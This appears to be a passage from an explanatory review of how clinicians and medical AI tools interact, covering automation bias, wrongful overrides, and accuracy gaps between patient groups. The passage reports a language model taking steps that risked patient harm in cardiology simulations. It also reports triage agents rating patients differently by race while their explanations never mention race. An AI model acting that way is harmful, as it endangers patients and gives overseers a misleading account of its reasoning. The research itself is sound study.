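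Large trials of patients avoid much of this difficulty because their results include any mistakes clinicians made under the AI's influence. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was the same. Some readers probably overlooked cancers that the AI failed to flag, but the AI's benefits outweighed the harm. The result applies to one AI product in one national program and may not hold for language models or risk scores.

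### Overruling an AI that is right

Clinicians also reject good advice, though automation bias gets most of the attention. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 physicians, about half of them general practitioners, in Turkish emergency departments. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse. Each physician gave an opinion before seeing a commercial AI's output. The AI was right about all 20 because the researchers had included only X-rays it read correctly.

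In 339 survey responses, a physician had first ruled out a pneumothorax that was present. After seeing the AI's mark, the physician chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these responses (62 percent) but not in the other 128. In some of those 128, the physician may have believed the AI but seen no need for a scan, and nearly a third of all responses in the survey were inconsistent in some way. How often physicians wrongly overrode the AI is therefore uncertain, but the share is unlikely to be close to zero.

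In the data from Chanda and colleagues, physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where CORA was right. The figures also imply that CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, about five percentage points better than the physicians who used it. Using CORA made the physicians more accurate, but their review of its answers added more errors than it removed. They corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but rejected 67 of its 644 right ones.

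Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had found a larger gap with GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. By Sánchez's account, the median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74 percent for those with only conventional resources, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. The physicians had to write their own prompts, so it is unclear how many dismissed a right answer and how many never got one. Goh and colleagues suggested both explanations but did not test them.

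Sometimes clinicians ignore a correct output because most of the tool's outputs are wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its alerts were right.

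Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that frequent false alarms erode trust and make clinicians less responsive. They suggest adjusting the alert threshold and suppressing alerts for patients already receiving treatment. They also describe Sepsis Watch, a system whose output goes first to a rapid-response nurse, who reviews it and decides whether to escalate. Hospitals that worked this way gave antibiotics sooner, though before-and-after improvements can have other causes.

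### When the AI is the better diagnostician

Wrongful overrides do more harm as the AI improves. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while a panel of 21 doctors solved about 20 percent. But the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

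Microsoft's next study, published in Science in October 2026, gave the physicians reference materials. On very hard simulated cases from the same journal, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

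Suppose one of these physicians reviews the AI's diagnoses in 100 of the very hard cases, and 17 of them are wrong. If she corrects those errors as often as she solves cases on her own, she fixes about six. Her review then raises accuracy only if she overrules fewer than six of the 83 right answers. She would probably fix fewer than six, since the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. If she reviewed the way the physicians using CORA did, keeping about 90 percent of right answers and correcting a third of wrong ones, accuracy would fall from 83 percent to about 80 percent.

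That result comes from a calculation rather than a trial, and physicians might overrule a stronger AI less often. It still suggests that a generalist who second-guesses the final diagnosis has little to add to an AI this good. She may add more by examining the patient and noticing that the record is incomplete. Somebody has to do this in a clinic, whereas in a simulated case the facts are available to anyone who asks the right question.

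An AI can also reach the right diagnosis after giving bad advice. Chen and colleagues replayed 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital day by day and had AI systems decide at each stage what to do next. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6 percent of its runs. In 35.2 percent of those successful runs, it had earlier made at least one decision that clinicians rated as risking moderate or severe harm. The most common failure across all the systems was leaving out an urgent step, which a reviewer reading a finished plan may easily miss.

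### Reviewers who disagree about what is wrong

A clinician can correct an error only if she recognizes it, and people with clinical training often disagree about whether an AI decision is wrong. In a pilot for the same study, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 AI decisions that an automated audit had flagged as errors. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.28 for whether the AI had made an error, 0.16 for the risk of moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for which decisions were unacceptable.

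If about half of the answers were yes, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that two annotators agreed on roughly 64 percent of the decisions, compared with 50 percent by chance. Kappa can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so 0.04 may exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, the annotators were far from agreement.

Experiments with planted errors largely avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a mistake. A hospital that counts how often its clinicians override the AI has to decide afterward which overrides were justified, and two reviewers could easily classify the same one differently.

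How a clinician objects also matters if the AI keeps giving advice about the same patient. Chen and colleagues tried different responses to 150 errors. When they told the system only that its decision was rejected, it fixed the error by the next stage in 24.8 percent of cases, hardly more than the 24.0 percent with no feedback. When they explained what was wrong and what to do instead, it fixed 73.6 percent. But a new and potentially unsafe problem followed within two stages in 30.2 percent of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7 percent of the rejections without explanation, so clinicians need to keep checking the AI after correcting it.

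### Skill without the software

Clinicians may get worse at catching the AI's mistakes if they rarely work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centers, in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced computer-aided detection. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one of these precancerous growths, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

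Sánchez searched for other direct evidence of such a loss, found none, and treats the result as an early signal. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the mix of patients may have changed, perhaps because doctors began to use the AI only for certain kinds of cases. A three-month comparison also does not show whether the loss lasts.

In a randomized trial of 685 patients, AI software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 percent to 54.8 percent. Patients would be most at risk if their doctor had grown used to the software and then had to work without it, for example during an outage.

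### Remedies for over-reliance

Having clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't stop them from abandoning that view. Physicians who used CORA recorded their own answers first, but gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians got the AI's opinion before forming their own and others got it afterward. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. Neither experiment tested scans with an abnormality that the AI leaves unmarked, where reading the scan first should help most.

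Explanations did poorly in the Jabbour experiment, and CORA's citations had mixed effects, but the form of an explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment in radiology, compared several formats. Radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it listed possible diagnoses, possibly because a list gave them less to check against the image than step-by-step reasoning did.

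Displaying uncertainty has better support, though only from a single trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light color for the advice in each case. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

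The ratings were an average from three other language models, which may have made the method look better than it is. ChatGPT would not necessarily have made the planted errors itself, so other models have a good chance of spotting them. When several models share a blind spot, as they may on an unusual case, the light beside a wrong answer could be green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

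Training is popular with hospitals because it is easy to arrange, but the trial in Pakistan shows that physicians can still be vulnerable to wrong AI outputs after 20 hours of it. Having physicians practice on planted errors, with feedback on the ones they miss, seems more promising than lectures. So far, these trials have used planted errors only to test physicians.

The main evidence for limiting time pressure and workload comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7 percent of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to replace a correct estimate with an incorrect one. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger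 because hurried experts gave the AI's estimate more weight.

Rosbach and colleagues did not test a cap on workload. Hospitals buy the software to save time, and a cap would use up some of that time. In MASAI, AI support cut the screen-reading workload by 44 percent. A hospital can use the time saved for more patients or give its radiologists longer with each scan.

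## Why AI accuracy differs between patient groups

An AI tool can be more accurate for men than for women, or for one hospital's patients than for another's, so clinicians have more errors to catch for some patients than for others. Most of these gaps come from the tool's training data.

### Where the gaps come from

The simplest cause is too few training cases. A model is trained to reduce its errors across all its cases, so a group with many cases influences it more than a group with few. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one common way of training models that read medical images and explain their answers. The model answers each case several times, and the training favors answers that score above its average for that case. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another, the smaller group supplies only about 1 percent of the training signal. If the model gets a hard case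 wrong every time, no answer beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that case.

A model can also learn to repeat errors in the diagnoses it is trained on. Suppose doctors diagnosed a lung disease in 90 of every 100 men who had it but in only 70 of every 100 women. A model that reproduced their records perfectly would miss the other 10 men and 30 women. A test against the same records would count those patients as healthy and show a sensitivity of 100 percent for both sexes. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which chest X-ray models underdiagnosed patients from underserved groups. Past underdiagnosis by doctors is one possible reason.

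More complete records can reduce this problem. VA hospitals' reports identify only about one in three suicides among their patients, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. Death certificate data give VA researchers a much fuller count.

Developers sometimes train a model to predict a stand-in for illness because it is easier to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used risk score used health care spending as a measure of need. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that spending was lower for groups with poor access to care, so the score steered Black patients away from programs that offered extra help.

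Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives hours from a clinic, and their care costs $7,000. A model that uses predicted cost to rank patients by need would rank the second patient lower, even if it predicted both costs exactly. The existing gap in access would make the model underestimate that patient's need, and checking its predictions against actual spending would not reveal the error.

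Poor images or sensor readings can cause errors even in a well-trained model. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and it can read too high in people with darker skin. If a patient's true oxygen level is 88 percent but the device records 92, software that raises an alarm below 90 will not raise one, and more training cases would not correct the reading.

Finally, the same threshold may miss more sick patients in one group than in another. Suppose software scores X-rays from 0 to 100 and flags any score of 50 or more. Of 100 men with a disease, 80 score at least 50. Women with the disease tend to score lower, perhaps because most of the training images came from men. Of 100 such women, 65 score at least 50 and 80 score at least 40. The software may distinguish sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups, but at a threshold of 50 its sensitivity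 is 80 percent for men and 65 percent for women.

Researchers often report a model's AUC (area under the curve), which would not reveal this problem. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it could be identical for the men and women in this example.

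Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a model's AUC and thresholds on 99,492 older records from US hospital patients with diabetes. The AUC differed between patient groups by as much as 0.262, a very large gap. Moving the threshold changed up to 49 percent of the model's decisions, so a hospital that adjusts the threshold to suit its staffing may also change which patients get attention.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

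When groups have different rates of disease, a tool usually cannot have the same sensitivity, specificity and calibration in every group at once.

For a tool that either flags a patient or doesn't, equal calibration requires that flagged patients have the same risk of disease in each group. In the table, 100 of every 1,000 people in group A have the disease, compared with 20 of every 1,000 in group B.

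| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B, equal sensitivity and specificity | Group B, equal meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 98.2% |
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 14% | 47% |

With equal sensitivity and specificity, a flagged patient has a 47 percent chance of disease in group A but only 14 percent in group B. To raise the chance in group B to 47 percent, the tool would need a specificity of 98.2 percent in that group. Raising the threshold for group B could achieve this, but sensitivity would then differ between the groups.

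The general relationship is

1 − specificity = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

where s is sensitivity, p is the share of the group with the disease and v is the share of flags that are correct. If s and v are the same in two groups but p differs, specificity has to differ too. The only way out, apart from a tool that catches nobody, is one that raises no false alarms, so that v is 1. Bellibatlu and colleagues credit Chouldechova with a 2017 proof of this conflict.

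The conflict affects VA's suicide-risk scores because men and women have different suicide rates. VA reports 37.8 suicides per 100,000 male veterans and 13.9 per 100,000 female veterans in 2023. If a score had equal sensitivity and specificity for both sexes, its flags would be correct about 2.7 times as often for men. If VA instead flagged everyone above the same level of risk, it would flag a smaller share of women than of men, and would probably miss a larger share of the women who die by suicide than of the men who do.

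Which measure should come first depends on the use. In cancer screening, where a missed tumor is the main danger, a hospital might reasonably put equal sensitivity first. For a program with limited places, there is a good case for making sure a flag indicates the same risk for everyone. Forcing a model toward equality during training can also make it perform worse within groups, as penalties for unequal treatment did in a 2021 study by Pfohl and colleagues, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues.

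### How many patients a comparison needs

A measured gap may also be due to chance, especially when one group is small. Suppose software finds 40 of 50 women with a disease, a sensitivity of 80 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a proportion is

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

where n is the number of people with the disease. For 50 women and a sensitivity of 0.80, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way. For 1,000 men, it is about 2.5 points.

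Suppose the software scores 80 percent on the 50 women and 88 percent on the 1,000 men. The measured gap is 8 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in the women's favor to 19 points in the men's. The men's figure is already precise, so adding more men would hardly narrow that range. If women made up 6 percent of the patients with the disease, a study would need about 830 such patients to include 50 women, and nearly 17,000 to include 1,000. An auditor who compares many groups will also find that about one comparison in 20 looks statistically significant even if no real gap exists.

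When an outcome is rare, even a large patient group may have too few cases to measure a score's accuracy precisely. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, tested VA's suicide-risk score on veterans who had recently been in jail, in prison or before a court. About 49,000 such veterans were in VA care in each month they examined, but only three or four a month died by suicide. The score failed to flag 82 percent of those who died (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 97 percent). Among all VA patients who died by suicide, it failed to flag 98 percent (97 to 99 percent). The score may therefore be anywhere from barely to considerably better for veterans with recent legal trouble than for VA patients overall.

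### A kidney-injury model trained mostly on men

VA's patients are unusual enough that a model trained on them may not work well for other people. In 2019 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, built a model that could predict acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead, early enough for doctors to act. DeepMind trained it on the records of more than 700,000 VA patients, 94 percent of whom were male.

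In a study published in 2022, Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how well DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury worked for women. They did not have DeepMind's software, so they rebuilt parts of the model and examined 278,813 stays at 118 VA hospitals and 165,359 stays at Michigan's hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the rebuilt model did worse for women than for men in both health systems.

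Cao and colleagues then tried to repair their version of the model. It combined 160 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and they added ten more trained on Michigan's patients, who were more evenly split by sex. At Michigan, the extra trees improved overall performance and narrowed the gap between men and women, but the gap grew when the researchers applied the extended model to VA patients.

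A shortage of women in the data can't fully explain that result, because the researchers still found a difference in performance when they matched women at VA with similar women at Michigan. They thought the likely cause was that VA clinicians treat men and women differently. For example, if doctors order fewer blood tests for women, the model has less information about them, and the hospital may also record fewer of their kidney injuries. The researchers did not establish which practices mattered.

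Moving a model to a new hospital often reduces its accuracy, even when nobody has tried to make it fairer. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, tested a different kidney-injury model across six health systems and attributed the losses to risk factors that varied between populations. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a more recent example, a model predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had an AUC of only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at new sites. Refitting it to local data raised the AUC to 0.75. In Cao's study, too, the repair worked for the hospital whose data the researchers had used.

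This kind of prediction can work about equally well for women and men. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, a study of intensive care patients, found no significant drop in performance for women or for any major racial group. The AUC was roughly 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes. The result is less certain for Hispanic patients because the data included relatively few of them. Similar AUCs also do not rule out a threshold that suits one sex better.

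### REACH VET and suicide risk

VA's best-known risk score, REACH VET, has had most of these problems. Each month, its original version used 61 variables from medical records to estimate each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The variables included recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, medications, diagnoses such as depression, and demographics such as sex and marital status.

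About 6,700 veterans a month, the top 0.1 percent, then appeared on a dashboard at their local VA hospital. A coordinator there works with each veteran's clinician, who contacts the veteran and helps write a safety plan (Government Executive, *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025).

The score identified patients at much higher risk of suicide but missed most deaths. Harris and colleagues recalculated it for all 6.3 million patients in five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide in the following month, and the score had flagged only three or four of them. Even so, the suicide rate among flagged patients was 19 times that of everyone else. The score did better when the researchers counted suicide attempts as well as deaths. Flagged patients accounted for about 15 percent of these events.

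Those figures describe only the score, so the help veterans get after a flag can still be worthwhile. McCarthy reports that the program led to more completed appointments, more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts. Researchers have not found that it reduces deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* found no link between inclusion in the program and suicide over six, 12 or 24 months, although the six-month estimate was compatible with anything from a 17 percent reduction to a 69 percent increase.

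#### The criticism

In March 2024 Disabled American Veterans, a nonprofit, warned that the score left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service). Two months later an investigation by The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, found that the score gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The score also treated being a White man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women, and it left out violence by an intimate partner. The Markup published the findings in *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). Shortly before, federal data had shown that the suicide rate rose 24 percent among women veterans from 2020 to 2021, compared with 6 percent among men.

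VA answered that the score put the people at highest risk first, whatever their sex. A spokesperson acknowledged in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that being male "does have a positive value" in the score. VA's defense of this extra weight is reasonable because male veterans die by suicide at 2.7 times the rate of female veterans, so a score that ignored sex would tend to understate men's risk and overstate women's.

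VA left military sexual trauma out of its suicide risk score. Matthew Miller, who ran VA's suicide prevention program, told The Fuller Project that VA had considered it but found it was not among the most powerful predictors. That finding does not fully justify the omission, because trauma could be a very good predictor for women and still add little overall. Women make up about 9 percent of VA's patients, so at the national suicide rates for veterans they would account for only three or four of every 100 suicides among those patients. A variable that identified every one of those women would barely improve the score's overall results.

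VA's records also make trauma look less important than it is. About one in three women tells a VA clinician that she experienced military sexual trauma. Anonymous surveys suggest the true figure may be more than two in three, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). In a study of 2,083 veterans who served after September 11, 2001, about six in ten of the women reported sexual violence in the military. One of the study's researchers noted that survivors can take years or decades to disclose such violence, according to WashU's *Mental health care may not keep pace with needs of women veterans* (2026).

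Suppose 60 of every 100 women have experienced such trauma, VA has recorded it for 33, and it doubles the risk of suicide. The other 67 women include 27 with unrecorded trauma, who raise that group's average risk. In VA's data, trauma would then appear to multiply the risk by only 1.4. This assumes that women with trauma face the same risk whether or not they disclose it, which may not be true, but it shows how missing reports can make a risk factor look weaker than it is.

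#### The revision

VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. VA developed it on the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019, with 650 predictors instead of the original 61, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*.

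The new trauma variable should help women who have told VA about their trauma, but the scores of women who haven't will still depend on other information in their records. Removing race as a variable also doesn't guarantee equal results. Ruffle and colleagues cite research showing that models can pick up characteristics such as race from other data, and REACH VET 2.0 uses facts about the area where a veteran lives, which may be linked to race.

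Oak Ridge describes the new version's performance as equitable across demographic groups, but that is hard to establish for deaths among women. The rough estimate above implies about six suicides a month among women in VA care, or around 300 in the four years of data. If the new score flagged about 2 percent of these women, as the old one did for patients overall, its measured sensitivity for women would depend on about six deaths. VA could learn more by also comparing suicide attempts, which are far more common, though clinicians may record those unevenly too.

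When a risk score works poorly for a group of patients, retraining it on that group may help more than adding variables. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* found that retraining the model only on veterans with legal trouble improved its predictions for them more than adding variables about their legal history. The retrained model correctly flagged about five more patients a month, all of whom attempted suicide, but it was no better at predicting deaths. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for women.

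### Recent tests on medical images

Dai and colleagues measured how accuracy differed between patient groups in models that read chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, ultrasound and photographs of skin. Across seven sets of images, one model trained with the standard method had an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. Most of the groups were defined by age or sex.

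Their remedy gives more weight during training to small groups and to groups for which the model often fails. When one group has 100 times as many cases as another, this raises the smaller group's share of the training signal from about 1 percent to 9 percent. The largest gap between groups in F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, fell by 43 percent. The method also reduced gaps when the researchers withheld patients' demographic details and let the software group cases by how hard they were for the model. This could help hospitals with incomplete records.

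But Dai and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same seven collections, which is an easier test than using them at a new hospital. Papers by Ruffle and colleagues and by Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fairness corrections can work on patients like those in the training data but fail on patients from elsewhere. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore needs to check it on its own patients.

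Other tests of AI on medical images have found little or no gap by age or sex. Ruffle and colleagues tested 18 models that outline brain tumors, using scans from 648 patients at two centers. The models did slightly better for men on one measure, and age had no clear effect. Medical differences mattered much more. For example, the models did considerably worse on patients who had only had a biopsy than on those whose surgeons had removed the whole tumor. Newer models also tended to perform more evenly across patients, apparently because they made fewer errors overall. An audit that looks only at age, sex and race could miss the patients for whom such software is least accurate.

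### Language models and emergency triage

Some developers now have several language models, called agents, discuss a case before answering, so that they might correct each other's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests whether this discussion removes racial differences in emergency triage, the decision about which patients need care first.

The researchers made copies of 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. Teams of five agents rated the urgency of each copy on a standard five-level scale. The study used five families of models and four ways of arranging the discussion, including one in which every agent read all the others' answers and one in which each agent read only the previous agent's answer.

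When the models worked alone, changing a patient's race from White to Black altered the rating in 6 to 11 percent of cases, usually toward more urgent care for the Black patient. With Llama, 99 of 110 changes went in that direction. Even after discussion, the teams rated Black patients as more urgent on average in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement.

The average gap was small, at most 0.07 of a level, which is equivalent to moving 7 of every 100 Black patients up one level. Ordinary errors were a much bigger problem for patients of any race, since the models' ratings were typically off by 0.7 to 1 level. Accuracy was nearly equal across groups. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than they were, so moving Black patients up sometimes brought their ratings closer to the correct level. Wang and colleagues still regard the difference as harmful because a patient's place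 in the queue should depend on medical need. They tested fairly small models that could run on their own computers, so the size of the gap may be different in the strongest systems of late 2026.

Telling the model that wrote the final decision to be fair had almost no effect on the gap. Removing every mention of race from the material that model received also had almost no effect, because the other agents' ratings already reflected the gap. When the researchers asked each agent to correct its own bias, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations.

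The successful methods acted before the agents formed their views. When every agent received a copy of the case with no race stated, the gap necessarily disappeared, and accuracy hardly changed. A hospital could omit race fairly easily, although other details in a real record may still hint at it. The researchers also gave each of the five agents a copy that stated a different race or none. When all five could read one another's answers, the difference between the agent told the patient was Black and the agent told the patient was White shrank by 67 to 94 percent. When each agent could read only the previous agent's answer, this method was unreliable and sometimes widened the difference.

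A nurse who reviewed these ratings would have trouble noticing the gap because she would see each patient with only one stated race. The agents' explanations wouldn't help her either. Wang and colleagues examined 1,983 explanations from cases in which the rating changed with the patient's race, and none mentioned race.

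## Whether clinician review narrows or widens the differences

If a clinician is equally good at catching an AI's mistakes in every group of patients, her review narrows the gap in accuracy between the groups. But she may be worst at catching mistakes in the groups where the AI makes the most, and then her review could leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

### The arithmetic for two groups

Suppose an AI is right in 90 percent of cases in group A and 80 percent in group B. In both groups, a clinician keeps 97 percent of its right outputs and corrects 40 percent of its wrong ones. The earlier formula, a·k + (1 − a)·c, then gives a combined accuracy of 91.3 percent in group A and 85.6 percent in group B.

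| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| With review, same habits for both groups | 91.3% | 85.6% | 5.7 |
| With review, only 20% of wrong outputs corrected in group B | 91.3% | 81.6% | 9.7 |
| With review, only 92% of right outputs kept in group B | 91.3% | 81.6% | 9.7 |

The formula equals c + a·(k − c). If k and c are each the same for both groups, the gap after review is the AI's gap multiplied by (k − c), which is 0.57 here. A clinician who corrects any errors, and reviews both groups' cases in the same way, will therefore always narrow the gap.

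If the clinician corrects only 20 percent of the wrong outputs in group B, almost the whole gap between the groups remains. If she corrects less than 18.5 percent, review widens the gap. A small drop in the share of right outputs she keeps has the same effect as a much larger drop in the share of wrong outputs she corrects, because right outputs are four times as common in group B. If she keeps 92 percent of them instead of 97 percent, group B loses as many right answers as it would if she made half as many corrections.

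### When both groups gain and the gap grows

Suppose clinicians working without the AI are right for 80 percent of group A and 77 percent of group B, a gap of 3 points. With the AI, and the same habits for both groups, they are right for 91.3 and 85.6 percent. Both groups are better off, but the gap has nearly doubled to 5.7 points, though it is still smaller than the gap for the AI alone. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, the comparison with unaided clinicians is usually the relevant one, because that is the care its patients get now.

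If a right diagnosis is all that matters, it is hard to call this a harm to group B, because wrong diagnoses among its patients fall from 230 to 144 per 1,000. If a hospital dropped the AI to restore the 3-point gap, 86 more of every 1,000 group B patients would be misdiagnosed.

The answer can change when patients compete for treatment. Suppose 100 people in each group need an operation, and the hospital can perform 120 and gives everyone it diagnoses an equal chance. Without the AI, it diagnoses 80 people in group A and 77 in group B, and about 59 operations go to group B. With the AI and a clinician who corrects only 20 percent of the errors in group B, it diagnoses about 91 and 82. Group B then gets about 57 operations, two fewer than before, because diagnosis improved more in group A.

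The hospital's alternatives also matter. If another product at a similar price would have brought both groups to 90 percent, group B has a fair complaint about the choice even though it gained. If treatment isn't scarce and the hospital has no better option, a wider gap seems a poor reason to withhold a tool that helps both groups. The hospital should still find out why group B gained less.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

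The central experiment on this question had a similar result. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, among others, from 39 countries. The main results come from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten images.

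Each physician saw a photograph, with no medical history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. If the AI suggested a different diagnosis, the physician could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, but most showed one of eight that dermatologists picked as likely to reveal a gap. About a third showed dark skin, defined as the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

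The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of two AIs. The first was a real neural network that was right on 47 percent of the images. The researchers created the second by correcting most of the first one's wrong answers, which raised its accuracy to 84 percent. On the eight main diseases, each AI was about equally accurate for both skin tones, with the weaker one scoring 56 percent on light skin and 58 percent on dark. Any change in the gap therefore had to come mostly from how the physicians used the suggestions.

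Even the weaker AI helped a great deal on the eight main diseases:

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, alone | 27% | 13% |
| First diagnosis right, with the weaker AI | 36% | 22% |
| Any listed diagnosis right, alone | 37% | 17% |
| Any listed diagnosis right, with the weaker AI | 60% | 47% |

With the stronger AI, primary care physicians' first diagnoses were right more often than those of dermatologists working alone, by 4 percentage points.

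Without AI, dermatologists' first diagnosis was right 5 percentage points less often on dark skin than on light skin, and primary care physicians' was right 3 points less often. The weaker AI widened the primary care physicians' gap by another 5 points. They probably improved by about 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark, according to a rough calculation from their average gain. Groh and colleagues found no statistically significant widening among dermatologists.

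Automation bias can explain only a small part of this gap, because when the AI was wrong, physicians replaced a correct first diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2 percent of cases. More likely, the primary care physicians benefited less from the AI's correct suggestions when the patient's skin was dark. That alone can produce a wide gap. If an AI were right 90 percent of the time for everyone, and clinicians corrected 40 percent of its errors in both groups but kept 97 percent of its right outputs in one group and 90 percent in the other, diagnostic accuracy would be 91.3 percent in the first group and 85 percent in the second.

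Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they find it harder to judge an extra possibility from the AI. Dermatology textbooks and training programs contain few examples of dark skin. In the experiment, primary care physicians who saw mostly or only White patients were 7 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin without AI help, counting a case as correct if any of their three diagnoses was right. All the physicians recorded their own view before seeing the AI's, but this did not prevent the widening.

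A doctor who is unsure can also refer the patient. Primary care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist than patients with light skin, which could make up for some missed diagnoses if the patients can get an appointment. But for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and sometimes fatal cancer, both primary care physicians and dermatologists would have ordered a biopsy less often on dark skin.

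The 5-point figure does not apply to a veterans' clinic in 2026, because a doctor there can examine the patient and ask questions, and current AI is far better than the network in the experiment. But an AI that is equally accurate for two groups can still help one of them more. Groh and colleagues ask how to weigh better accuracy against a wider gap, but do not answer the question.

### Studies since 2024

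The closest study to a replication, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found weak evidence of the opposite. In it, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 cases, balanced between light and dark skin. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time. With its help, the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 11.5 percent to about 33 percent, and the gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 percentage points to 2.9.

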